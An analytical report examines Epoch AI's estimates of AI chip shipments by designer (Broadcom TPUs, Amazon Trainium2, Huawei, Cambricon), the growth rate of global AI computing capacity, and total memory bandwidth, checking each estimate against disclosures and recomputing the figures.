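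Broadcom's custom-chip revenue now also covers more kinds of chips. *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, from Constellation Research, describes rising shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also began production shipments of a new TPU, the v8i, which needs to be added to the cost model.

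Broadcom's accounts now cover a smaller part of Google's TPU supply. Liu (2026) reports in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is a current TPU supplier alongside Broadcom and that Google is adding partners. An estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue leaves out any TPUs Google gets through other companies.

The 2025 method still gives a plausible figure for 2026. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom chips were 65 percent of that revenue, TPUs were 90 percent of custom chip revenue and each TPU cost $12,000, Broadcom shipped about 814,000 TPUs. Epoch AI's own estimate, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, is roughly 800,000. The close match is weak evidence, because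 errors in the assumed shares and price could cancel out.

Production forecasts give a rough independent comparison. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. A rate of 800,000 a quarter, or 3.2 million a year, falls between the two.

### Amazon: a count that was too high

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chips. Its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from the work than Broadcom earns from TPUs. Epoch AI doesn't estimate Trainium numbers from these partners' revenue. When it first published its estimates in January 2026, it relied mainly on evidence from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic.

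The two largest sites are in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana and about 320,000 in Mississippi at the end of 2025. Amazon said that the Indiana site had nearly 500,000 chips by October and would have a million by the end of the year. Amazon has not confirmed that the Mississippi site uses Trainium2.

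To get from about 1.03 million chips at two sites to a worldwide total, Epoch AI needed two more numbers. One was the share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips that were at these sites, which it put at 70 to 85 percent. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly from before the sites opened, was about 15 percent of its capacity at the end of the year. The other number was Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI put this at 60 to 90 percent and called it a rough guess. Using the middle of both ranges,

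1.03 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 million chips

A simulation of this calculation in Epoch AI's current documentation gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The January estimate, based on the same kind of evidence, was 2.5 million. Epoch AI recorded at the time that it was "relatively confident" Amazon had shipped more than 2 million.

On 5 February 2026, Amazon said in its quarterly results that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and executives said "over 1.4 million" on the call with analysts. Epoch AI adopted the 1.4 million figure on 23 March, which lowered its count by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. That was a little under 5 percent of the global total when the database launched.

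Epoch AI's main mistake was overestimating the number of Trainium2s outside the two sites, which it couldn't observe. If the sites held 1.03 million chips, the January estimate implied that almost 1.5 million were elsewhere, while the disclosure leaves fewer than 400,000. The sites would then hold about 74 percent of all Trainium2s, compared with 41 percent under the January estimate and 58 percent at the middle of the later ranges. That is possible only if both shares are close to the top of their ranges, meaning that almost all of Anthropic's Trainium2s were at these sites and almost nobody else was using the chip in large numbers.

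Some evidence available in January pointed to a lower number. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 for 2024 and a two-year total of just under 1.4 million. But the Morgan Stanley forecast was almost a year old by January, and it is easier to pick out the right forecast in hindsight. Omdia had estimated 1.3 million Amazon AI chips of all types for 2024 alone.

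The site counts could also be wrong. If the Mississippi site doesn't use Trainium2, the sites hold 51 percent of the total rather than 74 percent. The estimates for mid-2025 still appear inconsistent. Epoch AI now divides the 1.4 million deliveries into 300,000 in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half. That makes 750,000 chips delivered by mid-2025, the same number it estimates were already running at the two sites. This would leave no chips for Amazon's own services or for the capacity Anthropic had before the sites opened. Either the sites had fewer chips by then or Amazon had delivered more.

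Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses electricity to address the same question. It estimates that 1.4 million Trainium2s need about 1.2 gigawatts and that Anthropic was using about 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment of all kinds at the end of 2025. If half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, it was using about 58 percent of the chips. If Anthropic was using every Trainium2 at both sites, the chips would have taken about 64 percent of its power, which is within Epoch AI's range of 35 to 70 percent but well above the middle.

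Data centres are therefore good evidence for a minimum number of chips but much weaker evidence for the total, which also depends on how many chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI's plausible range in January, 2 to 3 million, was too narrow because the calculation relied on a guess about Anthropic's share.

Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running. If it means running, Amazon had received more than 1.4 million chips. The figure also appears to describe early February rather than the end of December, which would make it slightly too high for 2025. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate.

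Epoch AI's documentation lists no similar disclosure for Amazon's other chips. Its estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Each has about 30 percent of a Trainium2's computing speed, so even a million would provide around a fifth of Amazon's custom-chip capacity. The newer Trainium3 is a bigger problem for counts after 2025. Amazon made it generally available in December 2025 without saying how many it had, and Epoch AI left it out of its February 2026 model. Morgan Stanley had forecast 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025.

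Amazon was also exploring direct sales of Trainium chips to other companies' data centres, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Digital Applied (2026). Such sales could eventually give estimators a price for the chips, but Amazon's own data centres would no longer contain all of them.

### Huawei: choosing between analysts

Huawei sells two main AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C. Epoch AI compares outside estimates for these chips rather than using a revenue model. The totals in this table are in thousands of chips.

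| Source | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450 | 50 | 152 | 653 |
| Bernstein | 450 | – | 350 | 350 |
| 36Kr | 400 | – | – | – |
| Financial Times | 200 | – | – | – |
| Bloomberg | – | – | – | 300 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 400 | 50 | 200 | 600 |

For 2024, three of the four estimates of the 910B are close. For 2025, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein have similar totals, 805,000 and 700,000 chips, but disagree about the mix of chips. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis specialises in semiconductors and its analysis is far more detailed. Epoch AI saw the other figures only in press reports.

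The US Commerce Department gave a much lower figure for 2025, 200,000 Ascends of all types. Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory until the US tightened its export controls, and Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, the department's figure is the number of chips China could make without foreign parts, while the larger figure is the number Huawei shipped.

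Converting Ascends into H100e adds more uncertainty because their published specifications differ. Most sources rate the 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its variants range from 280 to 400 trillion. The 8-bit ratings are twice as high, so one 910B is worth 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. The usual 16-bit figure for the 910C is 800 trillion, while SemiAnalysis gives 780 trillion. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumes it is also about double the 16-bit rating, which makes the chip worth almost 0.8 H100e. If the 910C were no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit operations, its contribution in 2025 would fall from 460,000 H100e to about 230,000.

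With these assumptions, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total capacity at 180,000 H100e for 2024 and 530,000 for 2025. Its 90% interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000, looks too narrow, because Bernstein's chip counts, converted at the same average rates, come to about 390,000 H100e. Bernstein counts only 13 percent fewer chips than SemiAnalysis, but their total capacity is about 30 percent lower because fewer of them are the faster 910Cs. In its quarterly records, Epoch AI calls the intervals for Huawei's chip numbers "relatively unprincipled" and warns against taking them too literally.

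The same records can't show how Huawei's sales changed during 2024, because Epoch AI divided the annual estimates evenly across the quarters. Each quarter has 100,000 910Bs and 12,500 910Cs, even though Huawei was only beginning to produce the 910C.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026, from about 300,000 chips to about 600,000. Epoch AI already assigns 600,000 to 2025, so the plan doesn't necessarily imply growth over Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a more recent analysis, from November 2026, of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. As with Project Rainier, data from one site isn't enough to establish how many chips Huawei has shipped in total.

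### Cambricon: a count from an annual report

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei, but as a listed company it publishes how many chips it makes and sells. In 2025 it sold 117,436 chips of all types, including small, cheap ones for devices outside data centres, which it calls edge chips. Epoch AI has to subtract the edge chips to find the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip.

Epoch AI's estimate for Cambricon starts with 2024. Cambricon said its production grew by 409.84 percent in 2025, to 127,673 chips, so it made about 25,042 in 2024. Its unit sales grew by 201.57 percent in 2025, which means it sold about 38,943 chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats the 25,042 chips made that year as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 chips sold as edge chips. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.

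In 2025 edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,204 chips, and

117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s

The 2024 step is questionable because Cambricon's production figure covers all its products, so some of the 25,042 chips could have been edge chips. But other evidence supports the number. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80 percent of Epoch AI's figure. That is close to the 79.1 percent of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, which many people believe is ByteDance.

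An error here would make little difference to the 2025 result. Cambricon sold about 103,500 Siyuan 590s in 2025 if it sold as many edge chips that year as Epoch AI estimates for 2024, and 117,436 if it sold no edge chips. Both numbers are within about 7 percent of the central figure.

The implied price is another check on the estimate. Dividing Cambricon's 2025 data-centre chip revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by the estimated 110,232 chips gives about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, so the estimate is plausible if large customers got discounts. The implied price for 2024 is lower, about 46,600 yuan. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance negotiated a steep discount that year because it was almost the only large buyer, and that the US ban on Nvidia's H20 later increased demand for Chinese chips.

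Epoch AI counts each Cambricon chip as 0.26 H100e, so the company's 2025 sales came to about 29,000 H100e, or roughly 0.3 percent of the more than 10 million H100e sold worldwide that year. Its share could rise in 2026. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to produce 500,000 chips that year, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. But Epoch AI expected large-scale production of the 690 to begin only in the second half of 2026, and a production target is weak evidence of how many chips customers will receive.

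### The designers left out

Epoch AI thinks that chips from all the designers it doesn't track together probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It bases this on some research into individual companies, which it describes as mostly limited and shallow, and on analysts' studies of who buys advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It also argues that an untracked AI chip business as large as AMD's would have attracted more attention.

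The designers it does track had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the others would need about 2.2 million to reach 10 percent of the combined total. The available figures are far below that:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 900,000 and each had a fifth of that speed, they would add 180,000 H100e.
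- Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper. It probably sold fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of the year.
- Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running models quickly, told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025. At the price per H100e that Google pays for a TPU v7, that would be about 96,000 H100e. At Nvidia's prices it would be much less. Nvidia later acquired most of the business in all but name, so its future chips may appear in Nvidia's figures.

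These generous estimates add up to about 530,000 H100e, a quarter of the amount needed to reach 10 percent. Microsoft and Cerebras are harder to assess, because Microsoft has published little about the Maia chips it has installed and Epoch AI found little information about Cerebras's revenue or shipments. Those two and the smaller start-ups would have to supply the other 1.7 million H100e, which is more than Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s provide. This makes Epoch AI's limit believable for 2025.

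It is less secure for 2026, because Broadcom is now shipping custom chips for OpenAI and more of them for Meta. HSBC forecast that Google would provide 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue for the year. If custom chips were 65 percent of Broadcom's AI revenue in its third fiscal quarter, the 22 percent from other customers was worth about $2.4 billion. Some of that may have come from Anthropic's TPUs, which belong in the TPU count. If it all came from chips outside the count, sold at the TPU v7's price per H100e, those chips would add up to about 460,000 H100e in three months, almost as much as the estimates for Meta, Intel and Groq combined.

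## How much computing capacity has been sold, and how fast is it growing?

According to Epoch AI, the tracked companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of it in that year. The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI published an estimate of 3.3× a year in January 2026 and one of 2.5× in October, though the two share much of their data.

### The running total

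The table below gives capacity in millions of H100e. It is based on the quarterly records that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, but uses the corrected count for Trainium2, spread evenly within each period. Figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by chip designer.

| Year | Sold in the year | Growth in sales | Total at year end | Growth in the total |
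|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6× | 1.57 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.17 | 4.0× | 6.75 | 4.3× |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 2.7× | 20.5 | 3.0× |

These sums agree with the rounded figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts total sales at about 16 million H100e by September 2025 and about 20 million by December. In its figures, the total tripled during the year and new capacity grew 2.7×. Voronoi's figure for Nvidia, 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, also fits Epoch AI's record of spending in that quarter. Buyers spent $15.5 billion on GB200s, $32.0 billion on GB300s and $0.6 billion on H100s and H200s, which would have bought about 2.95 million H100e at the central prices for 2025.

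When Epoch AI launched the database in January 2026, it gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, which covers nearly the same chips as the later total of 20 million. Nvidia's and Broadcom's accounts then ran only to about the end of October 2025, so most of the last quarter was missing. The January records contain 1.5 million H100e for that quarter, compared with 4.5 million in Voronoi's chart.

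Epoch AI updated the database on 24 November 2026. If quarterly sales continued to grow 2.5× a year from 4.5 million H100e in late 2025, companies sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 42 million. This extrapolated total doesn't depend much on the growth rate, since 2× a year gives about 40 million and 3× gives about 45 million.

The same records give each designer's share:

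| Designer | Total to end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of total | Share of Q4 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% | 66% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% | 22% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | 5% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |

Cambricon sold about 35,000 H100e over two years, too few to affect the table. Google's share has risen the most, from 14 percent of sales in the third quarter of 2024. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from the Trainium2 correction, which raised Nvidia's share of total sales through September 2025 from about 64 to 67 percent without changing the estimate of its sales.

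According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold only about half of the chips by number. Its share of computing capacity is larger because many TPUs and Trainiums are much slower than an H100. The designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips in all by late 2025. The total in H100e happens to be about the same, because most older chips are slower than an H100 and most of Nvidia's newer ones are more than twice as fast.

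These shares are based on which company designed the chips, not which company owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Google, which also buys Nvidia chips, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### Fitting a growth rate

The simplest way to measure growth is to compare the same quarter in successive years. The January records give these sales, in thousands of H100e:

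| Designer | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832 | 2,373 | 2.9× |
| Google | 183 | 796 | 4.4× |
| AMD | 169 | 203 | 1.2× |
| Amazon | 132 | 388 | 2.9× |
| Huawei | 45 | 132 | 2.9× |
| Total | 1,361 | 3,892 | 2.9× |

The number of chips rose by about a fifth, so most of the growth came from faster chips. The table predates the Trainium2 correction, which removes roughly 34,000 H100e from the 2024 quarter and 169,000 from the 2025 quarter. With the correction, total growth falls from 2.86× to 2.80×.

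A comparison of two quarters depends heavily on whether either was unusual. Epoch AI instead fits a line to all the quarters, using the logarithm of sales:

ln(quarterly sales) = a + b × number of quarters since the start

Sales that multiply by the same factor every quarter form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A log-linear regression fits that line to the sales data, and its slope b gives a growth factor of e^b per quarter, or e^(4b) per year. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), or about 35 percent a quarter. The estimated doubling time was 7 months, with an interval of 6 to 8.

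That interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which measures how far the quarters scatter around the line. It doesn't include errors in the chip counts. It also treats every quarter as an independent observation, but Huawei has identical sales in all four quarters of each year, and Epoch AI divides Nvidia's fiscal quarters between calendar quarters. There are therefore fewer independent observations than quarters, and the interval should probably be wider.

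The 3.3× figure is hard to reproduce. Fitting the same line to the 14 complete quarters in the January records, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, gives about 3.9× a year. Adding the incomplete quarters at each end lowers this to 3.4×, mainly because about two-thirds of the sales in the last quarter of 2025 are missing. Epoch AI may have included that quarter in its fit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the trend's publication date as 9 January, and the company revised its estimates later that month, so the original data could also have had a lower slope.

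### Why the start date matters

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that quarterly sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In the January records, sales similarly rose 5.9×, from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

A single trend line from 2022 fits badly because it averages this surge with the slower growth before and after it. In the 14-quarter fit, sales are about 30 percent below the line in early 2023, 40 percent above it a year later and 23 percent below it by the third quarter of 2025. If growth had been steady, these gaps would be scattered instead of rising and then falling. The 3.9× average is therefore a poor guide to future growth.

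A fit to only 2024 and 2025, using the corrected Trainium2 count and Voronoi's last quarter, gives growth of about 2.6× a year. That is close to the October result even without data from 2026. Most of the difference between the January and October rates therefore comes from the choice of years, and little of it from a change in the market between the two publications.

The start date also matters because the records include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In January, Epoch AI wrote that these designers made up less than 10 percent of production in the first quarter of 2024 and that leaving them out earlier probably had a minimal effect on growth. In its own records, they account for about 25 percent of capacity in that quarter, or 22 percent after the Trainium2 correction. With only Nvidia and Google in the 14-quarter fit, growth falls from 3.9× to about 3.6× a year, a modest change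 but more than a minimal one.

The effect on annual comparisons is larger. Most of the apparent slowdown in sales growth from 2024 to 2025 comes from adding three companies to the count in 2024. Total sales grew 4.0× in 2024 and 2.7× in 2025, while sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.1× and then 2.9×.

An older Epoch AI estimate covers a longer period but only Nvidia's chips, whose total computing power had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019, doubling every 10 months. Hopper chips made up 77 percent of that total when the estimate was made, so the period includes the 2023 surge, and growth before the surge was probably slower than 2.3×. If so, the 2.5× rate since 2024 is faster than the industry's rate before ChatGPT, though slower than in 2023.

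### Growth in sales and growth in the total

Epoch AI fits its trend to quarterly sales, but in January it described the result as growth in total available capacity. The October title, "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", is more precise. Sales and the cumulative total grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth.

Suppose a count starts from zero and sales then grow by a constant factor g each year. After n years the cumulative total is proportional to gⁿ − 1, so over the following year it grows by

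(gⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (gⁿ − 1) = g + (g − 1) ÷ (gⁿ − 1)

The last term is always positive when sales are growing, so the total grows faster than sales. With g = 2.5, the total grows 3.5× in the second year of the count, 2.8× in the third and 2.6× in the fourth. The total's growth rate falls each year even though sales keep growing at the same rate.

The extra growth appears because the count leaves out chips sold before it began. The total for the end of 2022, 0.28 million H100e, includes less than a year of Nvidia's sales and very little from Google, and it grew 5.6× in 2023. If companies had sold another 0.2 million H100e before the count began, the true total would have grown 3.7×, from 0.48 million to 1.77 million. The same missing chips would be only 1 percent of the total at the end of 2025. A fit to quarterly sales is therefore a better measure of growth in the early years. Epoch AI had a similar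 problem with its estimates of how much capacity the largest cloud companies own. It started that series in 2024 because totals built on less than a year of earlier data were unstable.

For any single year, the relation is simpler:

growth in the total = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ total at the start of the year)

In 2025, companies added 13.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) to a total of 6.75 million, so the total grew 3.0×. Annual sales grew 2.7× that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times 2025 sales, the total will grow about 2.7× in 2026.

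Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from 18 November 2026 puts one-year growth in computing capacity at 2.6×. If that figure describes the cumulative total, it implies about 42 million H100e by September 2026, the same as the extrapolation from sales. The drop from 3.0× in 2025 would then be mostly the expected effect of counting over a longer period.

The total also responds slowly when sales actually stop growing. If companies had sold 4.5 million H100e in every quarter of 2026, the total would still have risen by 88 percent that year.

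### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests this may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ran to July 2026 and included no revenue from its new Rubin chips.

Quarterly growth is too uneven for a period this short to settle the question. Growth of 2.5× a year is about 26 percent a quarter, but quarterly sales growth ranged from 13 to 41 percent in 2024 and 2025. Sales grew fastest in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, when Blackwell sales took off, and slowest in the quarter right after. Growth will tend to look as if it is slowing if the data end just before a new generation of chips arrives.

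Growth estimates can depend heavily on when the data ends, as they do for Google's chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Measured against the January records for the same quarters of 2025, shipments grew about 1.6× in the second quarter and 2.5× in the third. A study ending in June would have found a marked slowdown, but growth had recovered by September.

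Nvidia's sales since then also show little sign of slowing. Its data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was 2.1 times that of a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that trend held, Nvidia sold about 2.7 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. This is only a rough check, because the revenue includes networking equipment and Nvidia may not have passed on the usual improvement to buyers that year.

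The slowdown after 2023 is well supported, because it is large and appears even when Nvidia's sales are considered alone. The evidence for a second slowdown is weak. With only ten quarters of data, a gradual decline in the growth rate, say from 2.7× to 2.3× a year, would be very hard to distinguish from steady growth.

### Errors in the total and errors in the growth rate

An error that affects every quarter by the same percentage changes the total but not the growth rate. Several uncertainties in the chip counts are partly of this kind. For example, if Broadcom's profit margin is consistently higher than Epoch AI assumes, the true number of TPUs is lower in every quarter. Leaving some chip designers out of the count would not affect the growth rate if their share of sales stayed constant. Even if their share rose from 5 to 10 percent over two years, growth of 2.5× a year would become only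 about 2.6×.

Errors in the estimates for different chips also partly cancel when added together. For the third quarter of 2025, the January records give 90% intervals for every chip except Amazon's. The central estimates add up to 3.50 million H100e. The total would be 2.84 million if every estimate were at the low end of its interval and 4.28 million if every one were at the high end, a range of about 20 percent in either direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 10 percent in either direction. The true range is probably between these two, because some errors are shared. For instance, the B200 and B300 prices depend on the same estimates of what a rack costs.

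Errors that change over time can distort the growth rate even when the total is nearly right. Huang's disclosure in October 2025 implies that Epoch AI counts too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwells. Scaling every quarter's estimates to match his figures would raise the total capacity of the Hoppers and Blackwells sold by 7 or 8 percent. But it would lower the estimate for the third quarter of 2024, when Nvidia was selling Hoppers, and raise the estimate for a year later, when it was selling mostly Blackwells, so growth between those quarters would rise from 2.8× to 3.2×. The Trainium2 correction lowered the total through September 2025 by 3 to 4 percent but hardly changed growth, because the original estimate was too high in both years.

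An error in the growth rate affects forecasts several years ahead more than an error in the total, because it compounds. At 2.5× growth a year, a total that is 20 percent too low puts a forecast about three months behind. Over three years, growth of 2.5× a year multiplies quarterly sales by 16, while growth of 3.3× multiplies them by 36.

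## How is total memory bandwidth calculated, and how fast is it growing?

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total was growing 4.1× a year. Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how fast chips generate text, so the group treats the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing capacity when both are measured in the same way. The 4.1× rate is not directly comparable with the 3.3× a year that Epoch AI reported for computing capacity in January, because the two figures measure growth differently.

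Epoch AI points out that 70 million TB/s is around 300,000 times global internet traffic. The comparison shows little beyond scale, because memory bandwidth covers only data moving between a processor and the memory beside it.

### Multiplying chips by bandwidth

The calculation is a sum over every type of chip:

total bandwidth = sum of (chips shipped × bandwidth per chip)

The chip counts come from Epoch AI's sales database and most of the bandwidths from manufacturers' datasheets. A chip's bandwidth depends on how many stacks of memory it has and how fast each stack is. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that the H100 has five stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H100's stacks provide about 0.67 TB/s each, for a total of 3.35 TB/s, and the H200's provide 0.8 TB/s each, for a total of 4.8 TB/s.

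To account for uncertainty in the chip numbers, Epoch AI again runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws each quarter's number from a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to the database's central estimate and 90% interval. For the third quarter of 2025, the central estimate is 347,000 B200s, with an interval of 298,000 to 404,000. At 8 TB/s per chip, these B200s add 2.8 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.2 million.

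Some chips come in several versions with different memory. Epoch AI uses the most popular version where it can identify one, such as the 80-gigabyte A100, and otherwise takes the geometric mean of the versions. To test the effect of these choices, it repeated the calculation with randomly chosen versions. The total ranged from 68 to 75 million TB/s, and growth ranged from 4.0× to 4.5× a year. These ranges cover only uncertainty about which versions companies sold, so the true total could fall outside them if the number of chips is wrong.

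An overcount of Trainium2 chips seems to have inflated the published total of 70 million TB/s. Multiplying the chip counts in Epoch AI's January 2026 records by each chip's rated bandwidth gives nearly the same total, about 69 million TB/s. Those records predate a correction that removed 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. At 2.9 TB/s each, the extra chips account for 3.2 million TB/s. Without them, the published total would be about 67 million TB/s, just below the bottom of the range.

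The close match also suggests that the 70 million figure, like the January records, leaves out most of the last quarter of 2025. With the corrected Trainium2 count and a full last quarter, the total at the end of 2025 is about 75 million TB/s.

### Separating H100s from H200s

Nvidia doesn't separate H100s from H200s in its accounts. An H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth than an H100, so Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly the H200 replaced the H100.

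Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of sales followed a logistic S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A standard way to write the curve is

H200 share at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here L is the share at which the curve levels off, k sets the speed of the change, and t₀ is the crossover date, when H200s made up about half of sales. Epoch AI describes the speed by how long the share took to rise from 20 to 80 percent, which is 2.77 ÷ k if L is 100 percent.

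The group fit the curve to six pieces of public evidence. Four are about the H200's share in a particular quarter, and all four rely on reports by the market researcher TrendForce.

| Quarter | Evidence | H200 share |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Mass production began late in the quarter | about 5% |
| Q3 2024 | Deliveries had begun, but most orders were still for the H100 | about 25% |
| Q4 2024 | TrendForce had expected the H200 to become Nvidia's main product, and Blackwell was late | about 55% |
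| Q1 2025 | TrendForce had expected the H100 to phase out once customers completed existing orders | about 85% |

The other two are totals: about 2 million H200s produced by the start of 2026, and the 4 million Hoppers that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China.

A curve that reaches 50 percent at the start of November 2024 and takes about five and a half months to rise from 20 to 80 percent fits the table well. It gives shares of 6, 22, 56 and 86 percent. Epoch AI uses many such curves. It draws random values for the crossover date, the speed and the final share, and weights each resulting curve by how well it matches the six data points. A curve with the same shape but a crossover six months later would put the H200's share at only 6 percent in the last quarter of 2024 and 22 percent in the next, so it would get very little weight. The published estimate is the weighted median, the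 value with half of the total weight on either side.

The percentages are less certain than they look. TrendForce wrote that the H200's share in the third quarter of 2024 was "limited", and Epoch AI interpreted that as 25 percent. The figures for the following two quarters rest on a forecast from September 2024. Huang's figure of 4 million limits the total number of Hoppers but doesn't show how many were H200s.

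The production total is the most doubtful of the six. A US export rule from January 2026 limits H200 exports to China to half of Nvidia's cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that shipments to China could reach 1 million. Epoch AI inferred that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s, of which 1.3 million had shipped and 700,000, according to Reuters, were in inventory. But if 1 million is half of US sales, 2 million would be the number sold in the US, not the number produced.

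Applying the example curve to the January records gives about 1.25 million H200s shipped, which agrees with the 1.3 million. Sales of 2 million would mean that H200s made up more than 90 percent of all H100s and H200s sold after June 2024, which contradicts TrendForce's account of that summer. Bloomberg's figure of 1 million may not have been calculated from the limit.

The split between H100s and H200s has little effect on the total. If Nvidia did ship 2 million H200s instead of 1.25 million, total bandwidth would rise by about 1.1 million TB/s, or less than 2 percent. Even the extreme cases differ by only 3.2 million TB/s, which is no larger than the effect of miscounting Trainium2s. The 4.3 million H100s and H200s in the January records would have 14.4 million TB/s if they were all H100s, and 17.6 million if every one sold after June 2024 was an H200.

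### Bandwidth per H100e

The table compares each chip's bandwidth with its computing capacity. The figures for the A100, H200, B200 and B300 are IFP's numbers for eight-chip servers divided by eight, and the others are manufacturers' ratings.

| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e | TB/s per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
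| H20 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 27 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| B300 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| TPU v6e | 1.6 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| TPU v7 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the export rules but kept its memory fast. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but a single H20 has 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

Which measure describes the chip better depends on the work. In the earlier example of a model with 50 billion one-byte weights, writing one token for a single user takes an H100 about 15 milliseconds and an H20 only 12.5, nearly all of it spent reading the weights. The arithmetic takes the H20 about 0.34 milliseconds per user, so at around 37 users it takes as long as reading the weights. With 300 users, the H20 needs about 100 milliseconds to write one token for each user, while the H100 still needs only about 15, assuming the users'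 working data fits in memory and takes no time to read. The H20 is therefore faster with a few users but much slower with many. IFP similarly calls the H20 highly competitive on price for some kinds of inference (running a trained model).

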